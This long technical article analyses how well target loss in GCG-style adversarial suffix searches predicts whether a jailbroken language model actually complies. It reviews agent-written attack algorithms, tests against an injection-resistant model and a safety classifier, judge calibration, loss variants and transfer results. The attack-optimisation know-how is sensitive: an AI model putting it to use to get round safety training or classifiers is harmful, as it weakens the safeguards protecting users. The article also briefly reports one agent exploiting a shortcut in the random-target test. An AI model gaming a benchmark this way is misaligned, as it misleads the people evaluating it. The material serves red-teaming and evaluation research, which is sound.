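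In the main experiment, each target was a sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The model received only the text that the search was optimising, with no request. Random targets have no meaning for a search to exploit, so the loss mostly measures how good the algorithm is at optimisation. The loss can measure every improvement, whereas a check for an exact match would miss partial progress and a harmfulness judge would be useless on random tokens.

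For comparison, the researchers used a standard automated tuning program on 25 of the existing methods, with 100 trials for each. The best loss was 1.41. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 beat this with its sixth algorithm, and its 82nd reached a loss about ten times lower. These gains carried over to random targets the agent hadn't used during development. The tuned methods kept improving on their training targets after they had stopped improving on others.

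Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent's best training loss was 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. The results are therefore better evidence that an agent can use the loss to refine known ideas than that it can invent new ones.

The random-target test also has a shortcut. The search could use fifteen input tokens for a ten-token target, which leaves enough room for the target itself and an instruction to repeat it. Such an input can achieve a low loss even if the optimisation method is no better in general. Only one agent in the study, running on GPT-5.5, found this strategy.

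The researchers then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist instructions hidden in its data. The best agent-written algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. The agent had developed it on other models and only with random targets, so this is good evidence that the algorithm works more widely. But success in this test meant making the model output one particular word. As with the random tokens, producing the target was the whole goal, so lowering the loss almost directly raised the success rate.

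The researchers also had agents develop algorithms using a single request to a safety classifier. The existing methods reached nearly zero loss on that request, but they had higher losses and lower success rates than the agents' algorithms on new requests.

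## What does a low loss prove about compliance?

A low loss proves that the model is likely to begin its answer with the target. Whether the answer then does what the prompt asked depends on two quantities that the loss doesn't include. Every answer either starts with the target or it doesn't, so the probability that the model complies is

P(comply | x) = p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here p = exp(−L) is the probability of the target, c is the share of answers starting with the target that comply, and d is the share of all other answers that comply.

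If only p is known, any compliance rate is possible. Whatever the loss, the model never complies if c and d are both 0, and always complies if both are 1. If c is also known, the compliance rate must lie between p·c and p·c + (1 − p), a range that shrinks towards c as p approaches 1. At a loss of 0.01, for example, the compliance rate is within one percentage point of c. A very low loss therefore shows that the compliance rate is close to c, but not what c is.

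Ranking prompts by loss can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one prompt tells the limerick model which words to begin with, and the model usually obeys but then explains why it doesn't write limericks. Another prompt asks for a few lines for a birthday card, and the model often skips those opening words and starts on the verse. The second prompt has the higher loss even though it gets the model to write verse more often.

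| | p | Loss | c | d | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompt | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Birthday prompt | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.42 |

A search on target loss would keep the scripted prompt, even though the birthday prompt produces a limerick more than four times as often. About 90% of the birthday prompt's limericks come in answers that don't start with the target.

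Making the target more likely doesn't by itself lower the compliance rate here. If c and d had stayed at the birthday prompt's values, raising p from 0.05 to 0.90 would have raised the rate from 0.42 to 0.76. The fall in c from 0.8 to 0.1 then lowers the rate by 0.63, and the fall in d lowers it by another 0.04.

The value of c can change in this way because the model continues from the prompt as well as from its own opening. Prefilling the target sets p to 1, so the success rate of prefilling measures c, but only for the prompt used in that test. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) wanted targets with a high c under the prompt that a search would eventually find. That prompt is unknown until the search ends, so they estimated c by prefilling after a handwritten prompt. Across four models and 50 requests, these estimates correlated with the success of the prompts that the searches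 later found, so c seems to depend partly on the target. Prefilled answers still often failed for targets of the form "Sure, here is".

With greedy decoding, a loss below 0.69 already guarantees that the model produces the target opening, so compliance depends on the single continuation that follows. Reducing the loss further can change that continuation only because the search has changed the prompt.

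### The objective a search would ideally use

Zhu and colleagues write down the objective that a search would use if computation were no obstacle:

ideal loss = −log Σ P(y | x)

where the sum runs over every answer y that complies. This sum is the compliance rate, so the ideal loss always ranks prompts correctly. It is 0.87 for the birthday prompt and 2.41 for the scripted one.

The ideal loss adds the probabilities before taking the logarithm, and this order matters. Suppose only two answers would comply, and one prompt gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 while another gives them 0.1 each. The model complies about 90% of the time with the first prompt and 20% with the second, and the ideal loss ranks them accordingly. Adding the two negative logs instead gives 7.0 and 4.6, so the worse prompt gets the lower loss. This happens because the sum of logs penalises a low probability on either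 answer, even though the model needs to produce only one of them to comply.

Nobody can compute the ideal loss directly because there are astronomically many compliant answers. Sampling could estimate it, but Zhu and colleagues consider this too slow when a model's answers vary a lot. They also considered predicting the answer from the model's current state, but existing techniques predict only a few tokens ahead, and it can take hundreds of tokens to tell whether an answer is complete. A fixed opening avoids the problem because the search only has to compute the probability of one short text.

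The target's probability is also a sum, but over all complete answers that start with the target, whether or not they comply. The table divides each prompt's answers by whether they start with the target and whether they comply.

| Type of answer | Reduces target loss | Reduces ideal loss | Scripted prompt | Birthday prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with the target, complies | Yes | Yes | 0.09 | 0.04 |
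| Starts with the target, doesn't comply | Yes | No | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Starts differently, complies | No | Yes | 0 | 0.38 |
| Starts differently, doesn't comply | No | No | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Zhu and colleagues call an objective misspecified if answers that don't comply can satisfy it. The target loss is misspecified because the 0.81 in the scripted prompt's column lowers it as much as real limericks would. They also call it overconstrained because it requires one wording, so the 0.38 in the birthday prompt's column does nothing to lower it. The required wording may also be unnatural for the model. Llama-3, for instance, usually starts with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so a search has to change the model's style as well as prevent a refusal.

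Changing the length of the target trades one problem for the other. If the target were a complete limerick, every answer that started with it would contain a limerick, but the search would ignore all other limericks. If the target were empty, every answer would start with it, so the loss would be zero for every prompt and could not guide the search. Zhu and colleagues found in practice that longer openings tended to have higher success rates with prefilling but were initially less likely. Their method chooses targets by a weighted combination of the two measures. With equal weights, it would choose the target with the highest p·c under the starting prompt. They give c much more weight, which makes sense if we expect the search to raise p later.

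### Is target loss a consistent objective?

The idea of a consistent objective comes from research on classifiers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences against inputs altered to cause misclassification. It found that several of the original evaluations had used an objective that was a poor proxy for a successful attack. The paper recommends consistent objectives, for which a better score always means a stronger attack. It also describes a failure that doesn't depend on how intermediate attempts are ranked, in which even an attack with the best possible score may not work.

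Target loss can rank prompts wrongly, and even the lowest possible loss doesn't prove compliance. The limerick prompts show that a lower loss can go with a lower compliance rate. A prompt that always produces the target but never a limerick has a loss of zero, so a perfect optimiser could return it.

Geisler and colleagues argue that target loss is inconsistent for this reason. In their example, GCG found a prompt for Gemma 1.1 7B that gave the target a probability above 60%, yet the model completed the answer harmlessly. An attack can therefore fail despite a fairly low loss, but a single answer doesn't establish that c was low, or that a prompt with a higher loss would have done better. Their run on Llama 3 8B is better evidence, because the randomly sampled answers became more harmful on average while the loss on the fixed text was rising again.

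Their alternative is to maximise the judge's expected score:

expected score = Σ P(y | x) · score(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. If the judge gives 1 to every answer that complies and 0 to every other, this is the same sum as in the ideal loss, so both papers describe the same goal.

Geisler and colleagues also show that the usual objective is a special case of theirs. Their method samples answers and weights the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the judge's score. Suppose the sampler always returns "Sure, here is", regardless of the model, and the judge always scores it 1. The method then maximizes the log-probability of that text, which is the same as minimizing the target loss.

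The target loss relies on two shortcuts. The biased sampler returns the target every time, though the model would produce it only 7% of the time for the plain limerick request, so other ways to comply are never sampled. The opening then gets a fixed score of 1, the maximum, before the model has written anything after it. Neither shortcut would distort the ranking if c were 1 and d were 0, because the compliance rate would then equal p.

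Geisler and colleagues claim only that their objective is *asymptotically* consistent, meaning that it becomes consistent with enough samples. In practice, they use at most four answers at a time and don't correct for the bias in how they choose them. Each answer's weight also depends on the other answers' scores. An answer that scores 0.9 gets a large weight when the others are harmless and almost none when they also score 0.9, so loss values from different steps aren't comparable. They acknowledge that the loss can't be used directly as a consistent measure of progress over a whole run. To choose the final prompt, they add a large penalty whenever the greedy answer isn't harmful.

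### Does a judge's score solve the problem?

Even with unlimited samples, the search would maximise the judge's score, which isn't the same as compliance. Geisler and colleagues state that maximising the expected score maximises the probability of a harmful answer, provided the judge is well calibrated, so that an answer scored 0.7 has a 70% chance of being harmful.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this property in nine safety classifiers. They grouped each classifier's verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a classifier is 95% confident in a group of verdicts and 80% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points. An average above 10% usually counts as poor. The HarmBench judge that guided Geisler and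 colleagues' GCG searches had an average gap of 15.1% on HarmBench answers and 52.5% on the WildGuardMix dataset. The HarmBench figure is more relevant because the GCG searches used HarmBench requests, but it still doesn't meet the condition.

Good calibration on a dataset wouldn't be enough either, because a search changes which answers the judge scores. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to every five-line verse, and 80% of the five-line verses in a dataset are limericks. The judge is perfectly calibrated on these verses, but a search could still find a prompt that produces only five-line verses that don't rhyme. That prompt would have an expected score of 0.8 and produce no limericks. The condition holds only if the judge is calibrated on the answers to each prompt that the search compares.

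If the aim is only to rank prompts correctly, however, calibration isn't strictly necessary. Suppose a judge says yes to a share s of the answers that comply and to a share f of those that don't. Its average verdict for a prompt is

f + (s − f) · P(comply | x)

If s and f are the same for every prompt and s is larger than f, the judge ranks the prompts correctly however many mistakes it makes. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ between prompts. Suppose s is 0.9 for two prompts. The first has a compliance rate of 0.3 and an f of 0.05, so its average is about 0.31. The second has a compliance rate of only 0.2, but its failures are more convincing and its f is 0.3, so its average is 0.42 and it ranks higher.

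There is some evidence that judges' error rates depend on the search method. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' scores with human labels, using the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. For one judge and answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this probability was 0.64 for prompts found by ordinary GCG and 0.48 for prompts found by Geisler and colleagues' method. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the comparison leaves out most of the obvious refusals and makes the judge look worse than it would in general use. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the smallest groups had only about a hundred answers. Geisler and colleagues report no systematic problems in a random sample of their successful attacks.

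### When would the two rankings agree?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when it's safe to optimise a proxy instead of the real goal. They call two objectives hackable if some change in behaviour improves one and worsens the other. They prove that if a system can adopt any mixture of behaviours, and neither objective scores all behaviours the same, the proxy and the real goal are unhackable only if they rank all the mixtures in exactly the same order.

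The target's probability and the compliance rate fit this framework because each is the average of a yes-or-no score over the model's answers. If prompts could produce any distribution of answers, the two would agree only if answers complied exactly when they started with the target. If even one possible answer starts with the target but doesn't comply, a prompt that always produces that answer has a loss of zero and ranks above a prompt that works half the time, even though it never gets compliance.

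A real search has much less freedom because it compares a limited number of prompts. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of distinct behaviours, some imperfect proxy causes no reversals. Whether target loss is such a proxy depends on how c and d vary among the prompts compared.

The rankings agree perfectly if c and d are the same for every prompt and c is larger than d, because the compliance rate, d + (c − d)·p, then rises steadily with p. The compliance rate can still be low. If c is 0.2 and d is 0, the loss ranks every prompt correctly, but even a prompt with zero loss gets compliance only 20% of the time.

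If c varies, a lower loss has to make up for any fall in c. Suppose d is zero, so that the compliance rate is p·c. A new prompt is then better if

L(old) − L(new) > log(c(old) / c(new))

If c is halved, the loss has to fall by more than 0.69 for the new prompt to be better. Rewording the plain limerick request lowered the loss by 1.79, so the new version is better unless c fell to less than about a sixth of its old value. But a loss of 0.105 can fall by at most 0.105, which makes up for a relative fall in c of only 10%. The loss is therefore a safer guide early in a search, when prompts differ widely in p, than near the end, when differences in c can easily outweigh any further fall in the loss. When d isn't zero, changes in d matter too, mostly at high losses, where most answers don't start with the target.

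Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. They are less worried about complex behaviours that do badly on the proxy and well on the real goal, because a search on the proxy is unlikely to find them. The birthday prompt is an example. Missing it would make the model look more robust than it is, but wouldn't lead a tester to mistake a failed prompt for a successful one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive and proposes one based on correlation. Skalse and colleagues suggest relaxing theirs by ignoring reversals that make little difference to the real goal and by counting the pairs that the proxy puts in the wrong order. For target loss, that would mean measuring how often the prompt with the lower loss has a clearly lower compliance rate, among the pairs that a search compares.

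## How closely does the loss track success in experiments?

Prompts with a lower target loss succeed more often, but the relationship is loose. In experiments from 2024, prompts with a high loss usually failed, but those with a low loss could either succeed or fail. The prompt with the lowest loss was often not the best one the search found.

### Plots of loss against success

Liao and Sun ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with one randomly chosen request from AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They plotted the loss of the candidate strings at each step and marked the ones that worked according to both their keyword list and their classifier. Strings with a lower loss were more likely to work, but some low-loss strings failed and many strings with a higher loss worked.

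Liao and Sun's counts for larger sets of requests give some idea of how strong the relationship between loss and success is in general, which a plot for one request can't show. GCG normally returns only the string with the lowest loss. On 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, this string worked for 6, while at least one candidate worked for 23. This comparison makes the loss look worse than it is, because it sets a single attempt against many thousands.

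A candidate picked at random is a fairer comparison for the lowest-loss string. Across the 23 requests, an average of about 12,300 candidates per request worked. If each search sampled about 192,000 candidates, the number Liao and Sun give for a later test, a random candidate would have worked 6% of the time. The lowest-loss string worked for 6 of the 23 requests, or 26%. The table repeats this calculation for their other searches, including those for a single string to use on every request.

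| Model | Type of search | Average candidate | Lowest-loss string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | One string per request | 6% | 26% |
| Vicuna-7B | One string per request | 72% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | One string for all requests | 11% | 39% |
| Vicuna-7B | One string for all requests | 61% | 84% |

Choosing by loss beats choosing at random in every row, but on the Llama model the chosen string still fails most of the time. Part of the advantage comes from avoiding strings from early in the search, which the averages include. On a harder set of 100 requests, at least one candidate string worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 16 requests, but the lowest-loss string worked for only 1 of those 16. That is no better than a random pick, although 16 requests are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

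In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the attack success rates of strings that GCG had optimised for use on many requests, taking a sample of 50 at regular intervals during the search. Among the 50 from the last step, the string with the lowest loss wasn't the most successful, whether they counted answers without refusal phrases or used HarmBench's judge. The most successful string from the whole search didn't have the lowest loss either.

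The last-step comparison is a hard test for the loss. All of GCG's candidates at a given step differ from the current string by one token, so their losses were probably close together, and differences in how the model continues after the opening can easily outweigh small differences in loss. Some of the lead of the top string out of 50 is also due to luck. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the loss chooses between near-copies than of how well it distinguishes good strings from bad ones.

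In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024), Xie, Gao and colleagues plotted loss against success for Vicuna-13B on AdvBench's test set of about 100 requests. Strings with a high loss mostly failed. At low losses, successes and failures overlapped too much for the loss to separate them. The researchers give this overlap as a reason for replacing the loss with their own score.

One would expect this pattern if answers that don't start with the target rarely succeed. A high loss then almost rules out success, while at a low loss success depends on what follows the opening. But Xie and colleagues defined success by keyword matching, which probably adds to the overlap. Zhou and colleagues found that Vicuna and Mistral models often answered a harmful request and then added a warning at the end. A keyword list can count such an answer as a refusal, so some of the low-loss "failures"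 on Vicuna-13B may have been successes.

### The first-token problem

Some low-loss strings fail because the model is still likely to open with a refusal, as Liao and Sun found on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For these strings, they ranked the whole vocabulary by probability at each position of the target. The target's token ranked at or near the top from the second position on, but much lower at the first position.

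Suppose a target has ten tokens and a search is comparing two prompts. Prompt A gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine 0.99. Prompt B gives the first token 0.60 and each of the others 0.72.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first token | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| Loss on each later token | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Summed loss | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Mean loss per token | 0.309 | 0.347 |
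| Probability of the whole target | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Answers that start with the target's first word | 5% | 60% |

The search would keep A because it has the lower loss. But with greedy decoding, B produces the whole target because every target token has a probability above one half, while A produces a refusal, assuming some refusal word has a probability above 0.05. With random sampling, B starts with the target's first word twelve times as often as A.

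Zhou and colleagues attribute this problem to averaging the loss over tokens. Averaging can make A's loss look deceptively small, but it doesn't cause the wrong ranking, because A also has the lower sum. A ranks first because near-certainty on the nine later tokens offsets the low probability of the first. A does make the exact ten-token target slightly more likely under sampling, so B is the better prompt only if an answer that starts with "Sure" and continues in other words is also likely to comply.

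### Losses that put the opening word first

One remedy is to give early tokens more weight, as Paulus and colleagues did by dividing each token's loss by its position. Zhou and colleagues use a gentler version that they call cosine decay. The weight of token i in a target of n tokens is

wᵢ = 0.5 + 0.5 · cos(πi / 2n)

which falls from nearly 1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. In the ten-token example, multiplying each token's loss by its weight is enough to put B ahead of A. The formula printed in *Don't Say No* instead multiplies each token's probability by its weight. Taken literally, that adds the same constant to every prompt's loss and can't change any ranking, so the experiments presumably weighted the losses.

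The evidence for giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss is mixed. When Zhou and colleagues combined this weighting with a term that makes refusal phrases less likely, the lowest-loss string in the last step was also the most successful. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed to that result. In another test, weighting alone gave a higher success rate than ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-13B, according to two judges. Liao and Sun also tried weighting, but low-loss strings that led the model to open with a refusal kept appearing.

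A different approach is to make the loss depend mostly on the worst token. Entrants in a 2023 competition on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, did this with a function called mellowmax. If ℓᵢ is the loss on token i, the mellowmax of the n token losses is

M = (1/ω) · log[(1/n) · Σᵢ exp(ω · ℓᵢ)]

where ω is a positive number that the researcher chooses. When ω is close to zero, M is close to the ordinary mean. As ω grows, M approaches the largest single token loss, so good later tokens can no longer hide a bad one. With ω = 1, prompt A scores 1.07 and prompt B 0.35.

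The entrants tried to force 80 exact strings from four starting points each, or 320 runs, with the same step limit for both objectives. The share of successful runs rose from less than one in eight with ordinary GCG to more than one in five with mellowmax. The entrants cautioned that the competition's organisers had trained the model to resist ordinary GCG, so any unfamiliar objective might have had an advantage. Success also meant producing one exact string, and mellowmax may help less when a tester wants a full answer to a request.

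Nurlanov and colleagues go furthest in their search method RAILS, which scores the target against what greedy decoding would actually write. The loss on token k is

- −log p(tₖ), as usual, if greedy decoding has matched the target on every earlier token
- a large constant C, if greedy decoding has already departed from the target

Under this loss, improving later tokens brings no benefit until the first token is the model's top choice. RAILS mixes in a small share of the ordinary loss, presumably so that progress on later tokens still counts.

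The table shows each loss for the two prompts. C is set to 10 for illustration, and the RAILS row leaves out the ordinary share. Values are comparable only within a row.

| Loss, averaged over tokens where applicable | Prompt A | Prompt B | Preferred prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target loss | 0.309 | 0.347 | A |
| Cosine decay | 0.305 | 0.279 | B |
| Mellowmax with ω = 1 | 1.07 | 0.35 | B |
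| RAILS penalty | 9.30 | 0.35 | B |

The RAILS penalty had a small measured benefit. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the full method succeeded on 80% (±2 points) of requests, compared with 77% (±1) without the penalty. The basic search succeeded on 42%, and most of the gain over it came from choosing the final prompts differently. RAILS records every candidate it scores, has the model answer a sample of them, keeps those that a judge counts as successes, and tests these with a second judge. Allowing several final attempts per request mattered little, since a single attempt still succeeded 78% of the time.

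The search on the ordinary loss had therefore found strings that worked for many of the requests where its lowest-loss string failed. This agrees with Liao and Sun's counts. It also suggests that fixing the first-token problem removes only a small part of the mismatch between loss and success, at least on this model.

Nurlanov and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which 100 candidates to show the judge. Choosing only by lowest loss led to success on about 78% of requests. Choosing half by lowest loss and half from random steps of the search raised this to 86%. They attribute the difference to the lowest-loss strings often being near-copies of each other, which tend to fail together.

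### Does a lower loss carry over to other requests and models?

A tester often optimises a string on a few requests to one model and then uses it on new requests or other models. The loss can keep falling on the requests used in the search without the string working any better elsewhere, as happened with the tuned methods in *Claudini*.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether one long search or several short ones make better use of the same amount of computation. Their method, BOSS, runs several short searches, continues the most promising ones and then picks a final string. They optimised strings for 20 HarmBench requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested them on 200 requests, both on that model and on seven others, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Gemini 2.5 model. For the same total number of steps, several searches generally gave better results on the other models than a single search. The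 benefit didn't grow steadily with the number of searches, and the success rates alone don't show whether the single search had also reached a lower loss.

Their experiment on selection is more informative. A string is usually scored by its mean loss over the training requests, which can favour a string that does very well on only a few requests. Suppose string P has losses of 0.05, 0.05, 1.5 and 1.6 on four requests, and string Q has a loss of 0.85 on each. P has the lower mean, at 0.80, but if the model refuses whenever the loss is above 1, Q works on all four requests and P on only two.

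BOSS therefore excludes strings that bring too few requests below a loss threshold, then ranks the rest by a score that combines the mean loss with the mean loss over the hardest requests. The table gives HarmBench success rates when the underlying search is GCG. The last column averages the results for the seven other models.

| How BOSS chose searches to continue | How it chose the final string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Seven other models |
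|---|---|---|---|
| No BOSS: one long GCG search | Mean loss | 44% | 53% |
| Mixed score | Mean loss | 55% | 56% |
| Mean loss | Mixed score | 65% | 66% |
| Mixed score | Mixed score | 79% | 69% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in how BOSS picks the final string. Replacing the mean loss with the mixed score raised success by 24 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat and by about 12 on the other models. Both scores use only target losses on the 20 training requests, so averaging those losses must have discarded some useful information about success on other requests and models.

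The exact figures should be treated with caution. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the 200 test requests exclude the 20 used in the search. Their prompts also tell the model how to begin its answer, so some of the success on other models comes from that instruction rather than the optimised string. Some averages in the preprint don't match the results for individual models, and one differs by about five points. The caption to another table describes its margins of error as placeholders.

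Success on one model can also mislead about string length. Nurlanov and colleagues found that longer added strings worked best on Llama-2, the model they searched on, while shorter ones worked better on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. They suggest that longer strings overfit, meaning they exploit details of one model that others don't share. Longer strings give the search more tokens to adjust, and so more room to overfit.

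How well a string works on the request it was optimised for can be a poor guide to how well it works on other requests, even on the same model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used GCG to make 100 strings for each of 100 requests on four models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. A Llama-3-70B judge assessed the answers and agreed with human labels in nearly 99% of a validation sample. Some strings failed on their original request but worked on others.

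Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a string will work on a new request. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation. The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, were a better predictor. The average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a "refusal direction", and pushing the activations along it makes the model more likely to refuse. Strings that pushed the activations more strongly in the opposite direction were more likely to work on other requests. Requests whose activations were less aligned with the refusal direction to begin with were also easier to jailbreak.

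Strings optimised on target loss can affect more than the opening of a response. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 GCG strings on Gemma2-2B, each optimised for one request, against 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, but success rates varied widely. Prefilling also succeeded more often with these strings than with random ones. Since prefilling supplies the opening, the extra success must come from how the model continues after it, which the target loss doesn't measure.

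### Models that write differently

Using the target loss assumes that a model writes its answer from left to right and starts the answer straight away. Newer diffusion language models instead begin with masked positions throughout the answer and fill them in over several rounds, so no first word settles the rest in the same way.

Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*, applied GCG to the diffusion model LLaDA. Among ten candidate prompts for a single request, the only one that worked had the third-highest loss. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small and the loss is noisy. For a diffusion model, they had to estimate the loss by masking different parts of the target at random and averaging the results.

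Reasoning models raise a different difficulty. They write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, so a target placed directly after the prompt is an opening for the reasoning. To score the opening of the final answer, a tester would need

P(target | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(target | x, r)

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning r that the model might write. One pass through the model gives the second factor for one fixed r. Estimating the whole sum requires sampling many pieces of reasoning, which takes away much of the loss's advantage in cost. If the tester instead leaves the reasoning empty, the loss describes a situation that the model doesn't normally face.

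*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) adapts the target loss to reasoning models, but it does so to make them reason for longer, so its results don't show how well the loss predicts compliance. It compares the loss on target tokens with and without the prompt and concentrates on the tokens that the prompt affects. In "Sure, here is", for example, the word "is" is likely after "Sure, here" whatever the user asked, so a search gains little by trying to make it more likely. The plots by Liao and Sun, Zhou and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all concern models or methods built around an immediate answer. A reasoning model's output can open agreeably and still end in a refusal after a long passage reconsidering the request.

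## How can a model start with the target and still not comply?

A model can write the whole target and then refuse, stop, change the subject or produce something useless. This differs from the first-token problem, in which the opening never appears despite a low loss. Here the search has succeeded in producing the target, but these failures lower c, the share of answers starting with the target that go on to comply.

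### What comes after the opening

Suppose the target for the limerick request is "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot", and the model produces it word for word. The table lists ways the answer can still go wrong, with the category Zhu and colleagues would probably use for each. They count an attack as successful only if the answer is affirmative, complete and faithful (on topic, detailed and realistic).

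| What follows the target | Limerick example | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | "However, I don't write limericks." | Incomplete |
| Nothing | The answer ends after the target | Incomplete |
| Another subject | A short history of the limerick | Unfaithful |
| A joke | "Steep the verse for four minutes, then pour." | Unfaithful |
| A deliberately useless answer | Five lines that don't rhyme, presented as a limerick | Unfaithful |
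| Degraded text | "There once was a teapot teapot of of" | No category of its own |

Zhu and colleagues use "direct refusal" for answers that decline from the start, so they count a refusal after the opening as "incomplete". That category therefore includes both answers that turn into refusals and answers that stop without refusing.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these outcomes in attacks that use GCG's loss. Some answers repeat the target and then refuse in the next sentence. Others repeat the target but fail a harmfulness judge's check, for example because the model names a dangerous function and then writes a safe version of it. Similarly, the limerick model might announce a limerick and then write a haiku. The paper also mentions answers with safety disclaimers. A disclaimer is a failure only if it replaces the content, so a model that finishes the limerick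 and then adds a warning about hot tea has still complied.

In an example from Geisler and colleagues, Gemma 1.1 7B starts with the target but continues with a joke, which they describe as "almost mocking the attacker". The target's probability was above 60%, so greedy decoding was already certain to produce it, and a lower loss couldn't have made the model more likely to start that way.

### The 800 labelled answers

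Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and labelled every answer by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. On Llama-2, 24% of the answers were unfaithful and none were incomplete, so about two-thirds must have been direct refusals. Gemma-2 rarely refused directly and almost always gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. A better optimiser would therefore have had much more room to improve the result on Llama-2 than on Gemma-2.

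Zhu and colleagues then compared attacks that had reached different final losses. Attacks with lower losses led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

This comparison seems to pool the four models, which makes the trend harder to interpret. If searches on Gemma-2 tended to reach lower losses than searches on Llama-2, the low-loss group would contain more unfaithful answers and fewer refusals even if lowering the loss had no effect on either model.

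They also ran GCG on each model with added strings of two lengths, which allows a comparison within each model. The longer strings generally reached lower losses. The table gives the percentages for shorter and then longer strings, and its last column is calculated from the others. The verdicts come from Zhu and colleagues' judge, which matched the hand labels on 92% of the 800 answers.

| Model | Complied | Refused directly | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Complied, among answers that weren't direct refusals |
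|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13 → 26 | 72 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 24 | 47 → 52 |
| Llama-3 | 13 → 16 | 46 → 37 | 22 → 22 | 20 → 25 | 24 → 26 |
| Llama-3.1 | 17 → 17 | 48 → 49 | 17 → 17 | 18 → 17 | 32 → 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 11 → 10 | 4 → 5 | 17 → 12 | 68 → 74 | 12 → 10 |

On Llama-2, longer strings reduced direct refusals by 22 points. The lower loss did help, since compliance rose by 13 points, but unfaithful answers accounted for the other 9. On Llama-3, refusals fell by 8 points and compliance rose by less than 4. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 hardly changed.

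The last column is only a rough estimate of c, because an answer that isn't a direct refusal doesn't always begin with the exact target. The estimate varies far more between models than between string lengths. About half of Llama-2's non-refusals complied, compared with about a tenth of Gemma-2's. So even a search that always produced the target opening would have gained little on Gemma-2 unless it also changed the text that followed.

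In a third experiment, the search wrote the whole prompt instead of adding a string to the request. Direct refusals fell to 16% on Llama-3 and to 3% or less on the other models. Compliance reached 42% on Llama-2 and 47% on Llama-3.1, but only 14% on Llama-3 and 7% on Gemma-2. The failure rate therefore depends on the model and on which parts of the prompt the search can change, so the figure of over 80% does not apply to the loss in general.

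Most of the remaining failures in this experiment were unfaithful answers, which made up 82% of the total on Gemma-2. One likely reason is that the prompt no longer has to contain the request. For example, a prompt could ask the model to copy out the sentence "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot" and then explain its grammar. The loss would be near zero even though the prompt didn't ask for a limerick.

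### What prefilling isolates

An attack may succeed only 10% of the time because the search failed to reduce the loss, or because a low loss doesn't ensure compliance. In the limerick case, the model might write the target in only 10% of its answers and always finish the poem when it does. Or it might always write the target but finish the poem only 10% of the time. Assuming that answers with other openings never comply, both cases give the same success rate. Prefilling the target would raise that rate to 100% in the first case and leave it at 10% in the second.

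Zhu and colleagues ran this test by prefilling "Sure, here is" followed by the request. Direct refusals disappeared, because an answer that begins this way can't also begin with a refusal. But the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, because incomplete and unfaithful answers remained frequent. This rules out poor optimisation as the main explanation, since a search that produced the opening every time, without otherwise changing the model's behaviour, would still have failed on most requests.

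Zhu and colleagues describe prefilling as driving the loss to zero, but the prompt's loss stays the same because the model is no more likely than before to write the opening by itself. Prefilling gives the response the same opening that a zero-loss prompt would, but it doesn't reproduce any other effects such a prompt might have.

The result also holds only for the prompt tested. With the same prefilled words, the birthday prompt would succeed 80% of the time and the scripted one 10%, so a success rate measured on one prompt can be too low or too high for the prompt that a search finds.

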